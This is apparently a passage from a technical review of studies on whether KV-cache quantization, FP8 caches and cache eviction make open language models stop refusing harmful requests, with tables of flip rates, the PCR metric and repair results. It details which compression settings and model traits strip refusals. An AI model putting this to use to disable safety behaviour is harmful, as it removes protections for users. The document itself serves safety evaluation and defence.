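The bias also complicates the comparison with Qwen-2.5-72B, which had a flip rate of 0.2 per cent at 4 bits. Xu and colleagues present this as evidence that larger models tolerate cache quantization down to lower bit widths. But they describe the 72B setup as using one scale per channel, which would absorb a constant bias. They call this setup identical to the one for the 7B model, yet elsewhere they say the 7B model used one scale per token. The 72B model's low flip rate may therefore be due to greater robustness or to finer scales.

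### Longer contexts

The group also tested whether the damage grows with the number of cached tokens. They put 512 to 8,192 tokens of encyclopedia-style text in front of 100 AdvBench requests and compared a 4-bit cache with a 16-bit one at each length.

Qwen-2.5-7B's flip rate was between 91 and 100 per cent at every length, so it could not rise much further. Mistral-7B's varied between 1.5 and 13.8 per cent without a trend. Mistral refused only about 63 of the requests at each length, so these rates correspond to between one and about nine flips. The test rules out a large, steady increase in Mistral's flip rate but not a small one.

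The rounding method may be part of the reason. When every token has its own scale, extra text before a request doesn't change the step used for the request's keys. A quantizer with one scale per channel makes many tokens share a step. *Accurate KV Cache Quantization with Outlier Tokens Tracing* (2025) found that most tokens have similar values in the large key channels, but a few have much smaller ones, which widen the range and make rounding coarser for the rest. With a quantizer such as KIVI, a long document could therefore affect refusals in a way this test wouldn't detect. The longest context tested was also only a fifteenth of Llama-3.1-8B's break-even point of 122,500 tokens.

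## Whether outlier channels carry refusal

Refusal might depend on channels with small values, which lose precision when outliers stretch the quantization scale they share. Xu and colleagues call this case "outlier-crushes-safety." Refusal might instead depend on the outlier channels themselves, a case they call "outlier-as-safety."

Only the first case fits the hypothesis that outliers make quantization dangerous for refusal. A shared scale has to cover the outliers, so outlier channels keep more of their precision than any others. If refusal were carried by those channels, a model should lose its fluency before its refusals. Xu and colleagues are inconsistent about this. In their derivation, they treat outlier channels as well resolved under a shared scale, but in their conclusion, they describe shared scales as destroying refusal in those same channels. The arithmetic supports the derivation.

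### Per-Channel Reduction

To tell the two cases apart, the group took the layer where rounding flipped the most refusals and rounded its keys and values to 3 bits in two ways. One used a single scale for the whole layer, and the other gave each channel its own scale. All other layers stayed at 16 bits. Per-Channel Reduction (PCR) is the share of flips that the separate scales prevent:

PCR = 1 − (flip rate with a scale per channel) / (flip rate with one scale per tensor)

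In the first layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, 33 of 48 refusals flipped when all channels shared one quantization scale, and 15 flipped when each channel had its own. Per-channel scaling therefore reduced flips by 54.5 per cent (PCR = 1 − 15/33).

A version of PCR based on rounding error shows why it should depend on where refusal sits. Let R_c be the range of channel c and R the largest range in the layer. The variance of the rounding error is the square of the step divided by 12, which gives

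One scale per tensor: (R / (2^b − 1))² / 12 in every channel

One scale per channel: (R_c / (2^b − 1))² / 12 in channel c

Averaging over the set S of channels that matter for refusal and dividing the second line by the first, the number of bits cancels:

PCR_MSE = 1 − mean(R_S²) / R²

If R is 60 and the refusal channels have a range of 2, separate scales would remove 1 − 4/3,600, or 99.9%, of the error in those channels. If the refusal channels have a range of 54, separate scales would remove only 1 − 2,916/3,600, or 19%.

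The formula assumes that errors are spread evenly over one step, but they aren't when the step is wider than the channel's range. At 3 bits, a range of 60 gives a step of 8.6, so every value in a channel running from −1 to 1 rounds to zero, and the error is at most 1. If the values are evenly spread, this lowers the 0.999 only slightly, to about 0.98.

A bigger problem is that a refusal flips only when the error is large enough to change the answer. If 3-bit rounding is coarse enough to flip refusals even with separate scales, PCR will be low whichever channels carry refusal. A PCR of 50 per cent therefore doesn't mean that half of the refusal channels are outliers.

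### Values for eleven models

The group also separately tested rounding only the outlier channels (the 5 per cent with the largest activations), only the other channels, and only a random 5 per cent. For Mistral-Small, the outlier and random sets were each 10 per cent of the channels. The table gives the number of flipped refusals on the group's own 63 prompts, calculated from the published percentages.

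| Model | Refused at 16 bits | One scale | Scale per channel | PCR (%) | Only outliers rounded | Only others rounded | Random channels rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 56 | 3 | 0 | 100.0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 46 | 4 | 0 | 100.0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 52 | 27 | 2 | 92.6 | 2 | 1 | – |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 34 | 5 | 3 | 88.9 (40.0 from these counts) | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 48 | 16 | 2 | 87.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
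| Mistral-7B | 38 | 13 | 3 | 76.9 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 48 | 4 | 1 | 75.0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51 | 10 | 3 | 70.0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 46 | 9 | 4 | 55.6 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 48 | 33 | 15 | 54.5 | 15 | 24 | 3 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 34 | 8 | 4 | 50.0 | 6 | 3 | 4 |

The published PCR values for the eleven models run from 50 to 100 per cent. A model whose outliers carry refusal should have a low PCR, which Xu and colleagues define as below 30 per cent. They describe this case but did not observe a pure example of it. They interpret the values around 50 per cent as a partial overlap between refusal channels and outliers.

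Mixtral's published PCR of 88.9 per cent comes from a different test from the other models' figures. On the prompts used for those models, its PCR is 40 per cent, still above the 30 per cent boundary. The paper also gives three flip rates for rounding Mixtral's most sensitive layer: 67.3 per cent in the main results, 21.9 in the layer-by-layer scan and 14.7 in the channel tests. The 67.3 per cent figure also appears in a separate check on 200 AdvBench requests. In that check, Llama-3.1-8B has a flip rate of 100 per cent, although elsewhere in the paper rounding the same Llama layer alone flipped only 3.1 per cent of AdvBench refusals. The check probably rounded the whole cache, which would make 67.3 per cent a whole-cache figure.

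DeepSeek-7B and Qwen-2.5-72B provide the clearest evidence that outliers make small channels lose precision. In Qwen-2.5-72B, rounding only the outliers flipped two refusals and rounding only the other channels flipped one, but rounding all channels with a shared scale flipped 27. The same tests in DeepSeek-7B flipped zero, one and 16. If each partial test set its scale from only the channels it rounded, the damage came from the shared scale, and neither set of channels was fragile by itself.

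In Qwen-2.5-7B, by contrast, outlier channels do matter more than typical ones. Rounding them flipped 15 refusals, compared with three for the same number of random channels. Xu and colleagues also conclude that the identity of the channels matters and not only their number, but they compare the 24 flips from rounding the non-outlier channels with the three from rounding the random 5 per cent. That comparison can't support their conclusion, because the non-outlier set has 19 times as many channels as the random one.

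Even for Qwen, the result doesn't establish that the outlier channels carry refusal. Large channels have larger rounding errors, and an error in any important key can disrupt attention. The bias in Qwen's keys could also explain the moderate PCR. A symmetric 3-bit quantizer has only three levels on each side of zero, so if a channel always lies between 400 and 404, the quantizer rounds every value to 404, even when the channel has its own scale, and the variation between tokens is lost. If the per-channel test used symmetric scales, as the per-tensor test did, the bias would make PCR low for such a channel regardless of what information it carried.

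### Small calibration sets

Most of these values depend on few flips. Gemma's 100 per cent is based on three, and Yi-1.5-34B's on four. The standard procedure computes PCR from only 20 prompts, of which 19 are direct harmful requests and one is a request for private information. For Mixtral and Yi-1.5-34B, the 20 prompts produced no flips, so the group used 50.

To test how much the choice of prompts matters, Xu and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of 20 refused requests from AdvBench. Mistral-7B's PCR ranged from 0 to 100 per cent across the middle 90 per cent of these sets. Gemma had no flips in 95.8 per cent of the sets, even with the shared scale, so its PCR is undefined there. With all the AdvBench refusals, PCR was 74.2 per cent for Qwen-2.5-7B and 64.4 per cent for Mistral-7B. This reverses their order in the table and moves both across the 70 per cent boundary between moderate and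 high.

The group reports that PCR measured on a small calibration set predicted the right repair on new requests for all ten models in this check. However, it counts Mixtral as a correct prediction because the model's PCR was above 30 per cent in both calibration (40.0 per cent) and testing (88.9 per cent). No model could have failed by that standard, since none had a PCR below 30 per cent.

### The claim of 100 to 1,000-fold vulnerability

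According to the abstract of the paper, refusal occupies a part of activation space that is 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable to quantization noise than the whole. The argument behind this compares the energy in the refusal directions with the average:

α = (‖Π_S h‖² / |S|) / (‖h‖² / d)

Here h is an activation with d dimensions, Π_S h is the part of it that lies along the refusal directions, and |S| is the number of those directions. If noise with total power N spreads evenly over all d dimensions, the refusal directions receive |S|N/d of it. Their signal-to-noise ratio is then

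SNR_S = ‖Π_S h‖² / (|S|N/d) = α · ‖h‖² / N = α · SNR_full

If a direction carries a hundredth of the average energy, α is 0.01 and its signal-to-noise ratio is 100 times worse.

The algebra is right, but the main text assumes a value for α and reports no measurement of it. Xu and colleagues write that if refusal directions carry far less energy than average, an α between 0.001 and 0.01 would explain their results. The abstract omits this condition. Refusal could depend on only a few directions without those directions having low energy, because α is an average per direction. A single refusal direction with average energy would have an α of 1 and be no more vulnerable than other directions.

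Flip rates and perplexity can't supply the missing value because neither is a signal-to-noise ratio. Researchers could check directly by measuring the energy of the refusal signal in each model's keys and seeing whether models with less of it lose more refusals.

### Rounding error along the refusal direction

The group measured one link between rounding errors and the refusal direction, using the most sensitive layer of Qwen-2.5-7B and of Mistral-7B. They computed the direction in that layer from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, much as Arditi and colleagues did. They then rounded the layer's KV cache to 3 bits with a single scale and projected the error onto the direction.

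| | Qwen-2.5-7B, layer 0 | Mistral-7B, layer 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the error | 131.7 | 29.2 |
| Component along the refusal direction | 7.50 | 0.91 |
| Component as a share of the length | 5.7% | 3.1% |

The component of Qwen's error along the refusal direction was 8.2 times as large, mostly because its total error was 4.5 times as large. The share of its error in that direction was only 1.8 times as large.

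Xu and colleagues present this as a contrast between a low-PCR and a high-PCR model. But Qwen's PCR of 54.5 per cent is moderate on their own scale, and on AdvBench Qwen had the higher PCR of the two. Even if the contrast held, one model of each kind would be too few to establish a relationship with PCR.

It is also uncertain whether these vectors control refusal. The group took them from the layer where rounding did the most damage, which in Qwen is the first, whereas Arditi and colleagues chose theirs by their effect on behaviour. That early in the model, the difference between harmful and harmless prompts may mostly reflect their wording. The cache and the residual stream also differ in size, so the projection depends on how one is mapped to the other. In Mistral-7B, a token's key has 1,024 entries and its residual vector has 4,096.

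### What the repairs reveal

Trying to restore refusals in a quantized model can test the explanation more directly than projections can. If outliers reduce precision in the channels that refusal depends on, smaller quantization groups should restore refusals. Keeping a few layers at 16 bits should restore them if the damage comes from those layers, regardless of which channels are involved.

The table gives AdvBench flip rates in per cent for groups of 64 channels, for 16-bit layers, and for KIVI, which uses a separate scale for each key channel.

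| Model | Bits | No repair | Groups of 64 | Layers 0 and 1 at 16 bits | KIVI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 92.0 | 2.7 | 79.2 | 2.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4 | 90.3 | 88.2 | 1.9 | 13.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 4 | 15.2 | 7.3 | 10.4 | 9.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

As the crushing explanation predicts, smaller quantization groups prevented 97.0 per cent of the flips in Gemma, while protecting the first two layers did little. OLMo-2-7B, which the researchers held back until the method was finished, behaved the same way. Its PCR was 100 per cent, and groups of 64 prevented 97.2 per cent of its flips.

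In Qwen, groups of 64 barely helped, but keeping layers 0 and 1 at 16 bits prevented 97.8 per cent of the flips. Protecting layers 5 and 22 instead, which an attention-based method selected, left the flip rate at 88.9 per cent. These results locate the damage in the first two layers but don't show which channels it affects.

KIVI prevented most of Qwen's flips, even though its mean squared error was higher than the ordinary quantizer's (0.78 compared with 0.59), so the location of the errors must have mattered more than their total size. KIVI gives each key channel its own scale, which absorbs Qwen's key bias. If 64 channels shared a scale, a large bias in one would reduce the precision of the other 63. KIVI's result therefore suggests that Qwen's flips, too, come mostly from large channels reducing the precision of small ones, despite its moderate PCR.

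KIVI was also tested at 2 bits on eight models, so we can check whether PCR predicts how much separate scales help. The last column is the share of flips that KIVI prevented.

| Model | PCR (%) | Flip rate, ordinary 2-bit cache (%) | Flip rate, 2-bit KIVI (%) | Prevented (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 100.0 | 91.8 | 2.9 | 96.8 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 87.5 | 85.3 | 66.4 | 22.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 76.9 | 80.2 | 46.3 | 42.2 |
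| Mistral-Small-24B | 75.0 | 41.6 | 1.2 | 97.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.0 | 58.1 | 17.6 | 69.7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 55.6 | 98.0 | 46.0 | 53.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54.5 | 80.2 | 62.1 | 22.5 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 50.0 | 83.1 | 47.5 | 42.8 |

PCR is a poor predictor of the share of flips prevented. The rank correlation between the two is only 0.14, where 1 would mean identical rankings. DeepSeek has the second-highest PCR and the smallest improvement. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship does not hold in the middle of the range and attribute this to other properties of the models. Two-bit rounding may be too coarse for DeepSeek even with separate scales. The ordinary 2-bit caches had also badly degraded the models' text, so KIVI may have restored refusal by repairing their language as a whole.

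### Repairs that backfired

Some repairs increased the number of flips. When Xu and colleagues rounded all of Llama-3.1-8B's layers to 3 bits, switching from one scale per layer to one per group of 64 raised the flip rate on their own prompts from about 47 to 68.6 per cent. They attribute this to refusal being spread over many layers. But when layers were rounded one at a time, only three of Llama's 32 had flip rates above 10 per cent, compared with 33 of 48 in Yi-1.5-9B, where groups of 64 reduced flips by a quarter.

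A plausible alternative is that WildGuard classified garbled answers as refusals, as it did when the group rounded both Llama's keys and values. Finer scales could have made such answers readable again, letting WildGuard classify them as compliant.

Protecting more layers of Qwen-2.5-7B didn't always help either. With a 4-bit cache, five of the 48 refusals on the group's own prompts flipped when layers 0 and 1 stayed at 16 bits, and four flipped when layer 2 did too. With the first six layers protected, 11 flipped. The group attributes this to interference where the 16-bit layers meet the 4-bit ones. At 2 bits, a system prompt asking for safe behaviour lowered Mistral-7B's flip rate by 35.0 points but raised Qwen's by 10.5.

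Rotation spreads outliers over all channels, so it should protect refusal in channels with small values and expose refusal in channels with large ones to more error. The group reports that rotation's effects followed the order of PCR in all eight combinations of model and bit width it tested. Rotation made Qwen worse at 2 bits, but Qwen was already incoherent at that width, so the result is only weak evidence that refusal partly overlaps with the outliers.

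The repairs also use more memory than the paper reports. It gives the overhead of protecting two of Qwen's 28 layers as 7 per cent, but that is the share of layers protected. Those layers store each value in 16 bits instead of 4, so the average rises from 4 to 4.86 bits and the cache grows by 21 per cent. The repair is still worthwhile because it brings the flip rate to 1.9 per cent. For Phi-3.5-mini, the recommended repair keeps 15 of 32 layers at 16 bits and the rest at 3, which averages 9.1 bits and leaves a flip rate of 6.9 per cent. An ordinary 8-bit cache is smaller and had a flip rate of only 0.6 per cent.

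### Whether refusal has a subspace of its own

PCR measures whether separate scales restore refusals, but not whether they restore refusals more than other abilities. If separate scales restored the ability to follow formatting instructions equally well, the outliers would be degrading channels that the whole model needs. None of the PCR tests includes another ability as a control.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) provide independent evidence in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* that safety shares its directions with other abilities. They looked for a safety subspace in five Llama and Qwen models with up to 7 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the base weights from the aligned weights to find the directions in which the weights had changed most. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on mathematics problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of the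 new weight changes that lay along those directions.

Changes along the directions had unusually large effects on both mathematical ability and harmfulness. Changes from mathematics training improved accuracy more than equally large changes along random directions did, and changes from harmful training made the answers more harmful. This suggests that the directions are not specific to safety, because safety-specific directions should have affected harmfulness more than mathematical ability.

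In a second test, the group trained a model on a mixture of 80 per cent mathematics and 20 per cent harmful examples, then removed the part of the resulting change to the model that lay along the alignment directions. This reduced both harmfulness and accuracy. It reduced accuracy more than removing random directions did, without reducing harmfulness any further. Ponkshe and colleagues also report that harmful and harmless prompts activate overlapping regions, with no distinct linear region for safety.

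These findings are compatible with the existence of a refusal direction. A direction can control refusal and still carry other information, and two kinds of prompt can overlap in most of activation space while differing along one line. Kharinaev and colleagues' SafetyBench result didn't change when they removed the refusal direction, which suggests that the direction is at least partly separate from the model's knowledge. In addition, most of Ponkshe and colleagues' tests concern weight changes from fine-tuning, which are very different from rounding errors in a cache.

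They do weaken the idea that refusal occupies channels that have little effect on perplexity. If refusal shares its channels with general abilities, coarse rounding should damage both, as it did in most of the severe cache failures. The best counterexample is still Yi-1.5-9B with a 3-bit cache.

Research on refusal in compressed models has mostly dealt with quantized weights. Kaya cites Chhabra and Khalili (2025), who found that 8-bit and AWQ quantization barely change the refusal direction, which keeps a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the original. A model can keep this direction and still refuse less if harmful requests no longer move its activations far enough along it. Kaya also measured this movement and found that it predicted behaviour poorly. This is another reason not to treat the 8.2-fold projection as a measure of lost refusals.

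Kaya also describes work by Razan and Shivam (2026) on 4-bit weights, in which the refusals that broke were the ones that had been weakest in the original model. That could explain some of the differences between models without involving outliers. Mistral-7B refused fewer AdvBench requests at 16 bits than any other model, so many of its refusals may have been close to the boundary between refusing and complying, where an error in almost any channel could flip them.

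A companion paper by Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, proposes that models lie on a spectrum from concentrated to distributed refusal, and that post-training, not architecture, determines a model's place on it. The eleven models differ in architecture, pretraining data and post-training, so comparing them can't separate the two causes. Qwen's key bias, which is part of its architecture, may explain the most extreme result in the study. A better test would apply several post-training recipes to the same base model, then measure flips for refusals and for ordinary instructions, with both shared and separate scales.

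## FP8 KV caches in a serving system

Most of the cache experiments so far simulated rounding in research code, but operators quantize the cache by changing a setting in their serving software. In vLLM, a standard choice is an FP8 cache. Two studies of refusal under this setting reached opposite conclusions. Xu and colleagues served Qwen-2.5-7B and concluded that an FP8 cache silently destroys safety. Kadadekar (2026) tested three smaller models and found no significant loss of safety in any of them. That study, *KV-Cache Quantization x Safety*, is a self-published technical report that has not been peer reviewed.

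### Qwen-2.5-7B with two FP8 formats

Xu and colleagues ran vLLM 0.13.0 on an RTX 3090 and sent the model 100 AdvBench requests with each type of cache.

| Cache | Requests refused | Refusals lost | Flip rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 99 | – | – |
| FP8 E4M3 | 93 | 7 of 99 | 7.1% (3.5 to 13.9) |
| FP8 E5M2 | 69 | 30 of 99 | 30.3% (22.1 to 40.0) |

In the group's simulation of a uniform 8-bit cache, the same model lost only one of its 515 refusals, or 0.2 per cent. In their ICML abstract, Xu and colleagues describe E5M2 as roughly 150 times worse. That ratio is fragile, because losing three refusals instead of one would have cut it to about 50. On HarmBench, the simulated 8-bit cache flipped 3.5 per cent of Qwen's refusals.

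The group tested only one model in vLLM, the most fragile of their eleven models. They also don't report perplexity or task accuracy for the served model, so the test can't show whether the lost refusals were the only damage.

### Three smaller models

Kadadekar used vLLM 0.19.1 on a laptop GPU to test Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B with an FP8 (E4M3) cache. The weights stayed at 16 bits, and the models always chose the most likely next token. The report includes 24,054 records, but the main comparison used 1,003 prompts per model, 518 for safety and 485 for general ability. Each model ran every prompt once with a 16-bit cache and once with the FP8 cache.

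The table covers the safety prompts. A negative change means fewer safe answers with the FP8 cache.

| Model | Safe at 16 bits (%) | Change in points (95% interval) | Safe to unsafe | Unsafe to safe | McNemar's p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 64.3 | −0.4 (−2.5 to +1.8) | 17 | 16 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 75.9 | −0.6 (−2.7 to +1.4) | 18 | 14 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 78.7 | −3.1 (−6.4 to +0.3) | 45 | 35 | 0.31 |

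The 3.1-point change for Qwen doesn't quite match its flip counts. A net loss of ten safe answers out of 518 is 1.9 points. Partial credit on some questions may explain part of the difference.

The last column comes from McNemar's test, which is for paired results like these. The test uses only the prompts whose outcomes differed between the two caches, because the others carry no information about a difference. If the cache had no effect on safety, each of these prompts would be equally likely to change in either direction. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. For Qwen, 80 prompts changed, 45 in one direction and 35 in the other. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 31 per cent of the time, so the result is not significant.

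A non-significant result doesn't establish that the cache is harmless, because a small or noisy experiment will often give one even when there is a real effect. To show that two conditions are close enough, a researcher can use an equivalence test. The researcher first chooses the largest acceptable difference, called the margin, then checks whether the data rule out anything larger. In the usual version, the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference has to lie within the margin.

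Kadadekar set the margin at 3 points in either direction. Both Llama models passed, which is evidence that an FP8 cache changes their overall safety score by less than that. Qwen failed, with a 90 per cent interval from −5.9 to −0.3 points, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no loss to a loss of nearly 6 points. Kadadekar describes this as missing the margin by 0.09 points, but that compares only the estimate with the margin. With an interval this wide, Qwen would have passed only if its estimated change had been within about 0.2 points of zero.

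The report also argues that the experiment was large enough to detect any loss of 3 points or more. But in its own power analysis, the smallest change the safety tests could reliably detect was 4.5 points, even with all three models pooled.

### Direct harmful requests

The safety score combines five tests. Two don't involve refusal: BBQ, which measures social bias with 198 prompts, and TruthfulQA, which has 50. Another 120 prompts are many-shot jailbreaks, which put a series of examples of unsafe behaviour before the request. Only 150 prompts per model are direct harmful requests like those in Xu and colleagues' test. Of these 150, 100 come from AdvBench and 50 are based on JailbreakBench, a similar collection.

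On these requests, the two studies largely agree. All the figures below are for E4M3, and the Qwen2.5-7B row comes from Xu and colleagues.

| Model and requests | Refused at 16 bits | Refused with FP8 | Refusals lost | Refusals gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, AdvBench | 99 of 100 | 93 | 7 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, AdvBench | 98 of 100 | 92 | 6 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, JailbreakBench | 37 of 50 | 30 | 7 | 0 |
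| Llama-3.2-1B, AdvBench | 65 of 100 | 69 | 1 | 5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, JailbreakBench | 26 of 50 | 28 | 2 | 4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AdvBench | 79 of 100 | 76 | 3 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, JailbreakBench | 33 of 50 | 36 | 1 | 4 |

On AdvBench, Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 6.1 per cent of its refusals and Qwen2.5-7B lost 7.1 per cent, while the Llama models gained more refusals than they lost. Most of the apparent conflict therefore comes from Kadadekar's averaging over different kinds of test and from Xu and colleagues' choice of model.

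The two results also look more alike under McNemar's test. In Xu and colleagues' E4M3 result, seven refusals were lost and one was gained, which gives p = 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Their confidence interval excludes zero, but it ignores the refusal gained. The E5M2 result, with 30 refusals lost and none gained, is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Kadadekar considers Qwen2.5-1.5B's flips on each set of requests too few to be significant. The model lost six refusals on one set and seven on the other, and gained none on either. An exact McNemar's test gives p = 0.03 for the first and p = 0.02 for the second, but neither is significant after correction for the 15 combinations of model and safety test. Pooling the two sets gives p = 0.0002, but the decision to pool them came after both results were known to go the same way. On the many-shot jailbreaks, the same model lost 15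 refusals and gained 17. A new test with more requests, all of them direct, could settle whether the loss is real.

The labels add further uncertainty. Kadadekar's main results rely on a program that searches answers for refusal phrases. As a check, a language model, Gemma 3 12B, judged the answers without knowing which cache had produced them. The two methods agreed on 75.4 per cent of answers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.43. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

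κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Chance alone would produce agreement on about 57 per cent of answers here, and the two methods closed less than half of the gap between that and 100 per cent. They agreed more often on AdvBench, at 90.3 per cent, but still disagreed on about 29 of 300 answers. Only 15 AdvBench outcomes changed between the two caches across all three models. Some labelling errors will cancel because they affect both caches equally. But a search for refusal phrases counts garbled answers as compliance, so it can overstate compliance for a model that the cache has damaged.

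The FP8 cache reduced Qwen2.5-1.5B's general ability by more than its overall safety score. Its accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 74.0 to 61.5 per cent. Across all 485 general-ability questions, 70 answers went from right to wrong and 37 from wrong to right (p = 0.002), the only statistically significant result in the main comparison.

### Context length, batch size and conversations

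Kadadekar also tested whether longer contexts or larger batches make an FP8 cache more dangerous. Rounding errors might build up as the cache fills, so Kadadekar put 256 to 2,048 tokens of harmless text before each request. In Llama-3.2-1B, the FP8 cache gave slightly more safe answers at every length. In Llama-3.2-3B, the difference was −3.4 points at 512 tokens and +4.8 at 1,024, with no trend across lengths. When Kadadekar sent one, four or eight requests at once, the effect of the cache was almost the same at each batch size.

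These tests covered only the two Llama models, which had shown no overall loss, so they don't show whether Qwen's losses grow. The contexts were also short, given that an FP8 cache starts to save time on Llama-3.1-8B only at about 7,000 tokens. The batch test could reliably detect only effects of at least 7 to 8 points.

In a third test, each harmful request came at the end of a five-turn conversation. Llama-3.2-3B gave the same result with both caches in all 100 conversations. In Llama-3.2-1B, safe final answers fell from 97 to 93 with the FP8 cache. Five answers changed from safe to unsafe and one from unsafe to safe (p = 0.22). Six changes are too few to distinguish a small effect from chance.

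### Why FP8 damages some Qwen models

The key bias that may explain Qwen's collapse with a 4-bit cache could also explain why the FP8 losses appear in Qwen and not in Llama. *Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs* (Zhang, 2026) provides evidence from accuracy tests in vLLM 0.33. With an E4M3 cache, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on the mathematics problems in MATH-500 fell from 71.2 to 1.6 per cent. Its perplexity rose from 6.27 to 231, while Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity rose by less than 1 per cent.

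DeepSeek trained two reasoning models on answers from its R1 model, one starting from Qwen and the other from Llama, so comparing them separates the effect of the base model from that of later training. On the first 200 problems, the Qwen-based 7B model scored 0.5 per cent with an FP8 cache and 71.5 per cent when its first layer stayed at 16 bits. On the full set, the Llama-based 8B model, whose keys have no bias, scored 67.0 per cent with an FP8 cache and 68.4 per cent at 16 bits.

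FP8 is a poor format for biased keys because its levels are far apart at large values. Suppose one channel of a key always lies between 298 and 302 because of its bias, while the other channels lie between −2 and 2. Near 300, the E4M3 levels are 256, 288 and 320, so every value in the biased channel becomes 288 and the differences between tokens disappear. In E5M2, the nearest levels are 256 and 320. A uniform 8-bit quantizer covering the range from −2 to 302 has a step of 1.2, so it keeps some of those differences. FP8's error in the biased channel is about 20 times as large as the uniform quantizer's, though FP8 is more accurate for the other channels.

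That error varies from token to token because the model encodes word order with RoPE, which rotates pairs of key entries through an angle that depends on the token's position. The rotation makes the bias drift from one token to the next. As the true value drifts from 300 to 310, the stored E4M3 value jumps from 288 to 320, and the attention scores jump with it. If the error were the same for every token, it would mostly cancel, because adding the same amount to every attention score doesn't change the softmax.

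Zhang computed the effect of the key bias under RoPE from the weights alone. In the first layer of three Qwen models, including Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the bias accounted for at least 99.7 per cent of the energy in the average key. Subtracting the average key before rounding almost completely repaired a 4-bit cache on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. These results support the key-bias explanation more strongly than the earlier results from related models. However, Zhang measured accuracy and changes in the output probabilities, not refusals.

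Zhang's results also cast doubt on the claim that the loss of safety is silent. If Xu and colleagues' served model was damaged as badly as Zhang's, any mathematics test would have exposed the problem. Xu's model may have been less damaged, since a model with a perplexity of 231 seems unlikely to refuse 93 of 100 harmful requests properly. The two versions of vLLM may have computed attention differently. If the damage was similar, short refusals may have survived errors that ruin a long calculation, or WildGuard may have counted broken answers as refusals.

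### Missing scale factors

vLLM can use an FP8 cache without calibrated scale factors, and poor scaling might seem an obvious reason for FP8 to do worse than simulated 8-bit rounding. Three results suggest that it isn't the main one.

Precision seems to matter more than range in an FP8 KV cache. With a scale of 1, E4M3 would clip any key entry above 448. If clipping caused the lost refusals, E5M2 should have lost fewer because its range is far wider, but it lost more than four times as many as E4M3. Zhang cites an earlier study of the Qwen-based 7B reasoning model in which E5M2 also did worse, scoring 0.33 per cent on MATH-500 compared with 4.33 per cent for E4M3.

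Xu and colleagues' small test on an AMD GPU also included a version of E4M3 with a separate scale for each channel. It lost three of the 19 refusals, compared with one for 8-bit integers, and its mean squared error was nearly twice as large. The difference of two refusals could be chance, but the larger error would be expected from the format's spacing. Multiplying a channel by a scale factor doesn't give FP8 more levels per doubling, so values between 298 and 302 remain just as hard to distinguish. Subtracting the bias helps because it leaves small numbers that FP8 can represent accurately.

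### Other differences between the tests

Model size doesn't explain the pattern well. The affected Qwen models have 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the unaffected Llama models have 1 to 8 billion. Larger Qwen models did much better in Zhang's tests. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model kept its accuracy with an FP8 cache, and Qwen2.5-72B's perplexity rose by only 0.95 per cent. Belonging to the Qwen family is therefore a warning sign but doesn't prove that a model will be affected.

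The software version is also an unlikely cause, because Qwen-based models lost accuracy in vLLM 0.8.1, 0.19.1 and 0.33. Hardware could still affect the exact number of flips. Kadadekar states that an FP8 cache needs an RTX 40-series or newer GPU, but Xu and colleagues ran theirs on an older RTX 3090. The two tests may therefore have used different conversion code.

The precaution with the least overhead for an operator is to keep the first layer of the cache at 16 bits, using a setting in vLLM. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this raised the score on 200 MATH-500 problems from 1.5 to 72.0 per cent and made the FP8 cache only about 3.6 per cent larger. Zhang warns that the setting crashes one of vLLM's attention programs on some models. Keeping the first layer at 16 bits would probably also restore refusals, because keeping the first two layers at 16 bits prevented nearly all of Qwen's flips with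 a 4-bit cache, but neither safety study tested this with FP8.

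## Deleting cache entries instead of rounding them

Operators can also shrink the KV cache through eviction, which deletes the keys and values of tokens that seem unimportant. The remaining entries keep all 16 bits, so they have no rounding error, but the model loses context because it can no longer attend to the deleted tokens. According to *A Simple Plug-in for Improving Eviction-Based KV Cache Compression* (2026), eviction methods discard low-scoring tokens permanently, so the model can't recover one that becomes important later.

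### A budget of 20 per cent

Suppose a prompt has ten tokens, and the latest query gives them attention shares of 0.36, 0.04, 0.03, 0.05, 0.04, 0.06, 0.05, 0.04, 0.09 and 0.24. A cache budget of 20 per cent keeps the two tokens with the largest shares, the first and the last. The softmax now divides all the attention between them, so their shares rise to 0.60 and 0.40. The other eight tokens, which had 40 per cent of the attention, now contribute nothing. If the fourth token was "not", the model can no longer attend to it when writing the rest of its answer.

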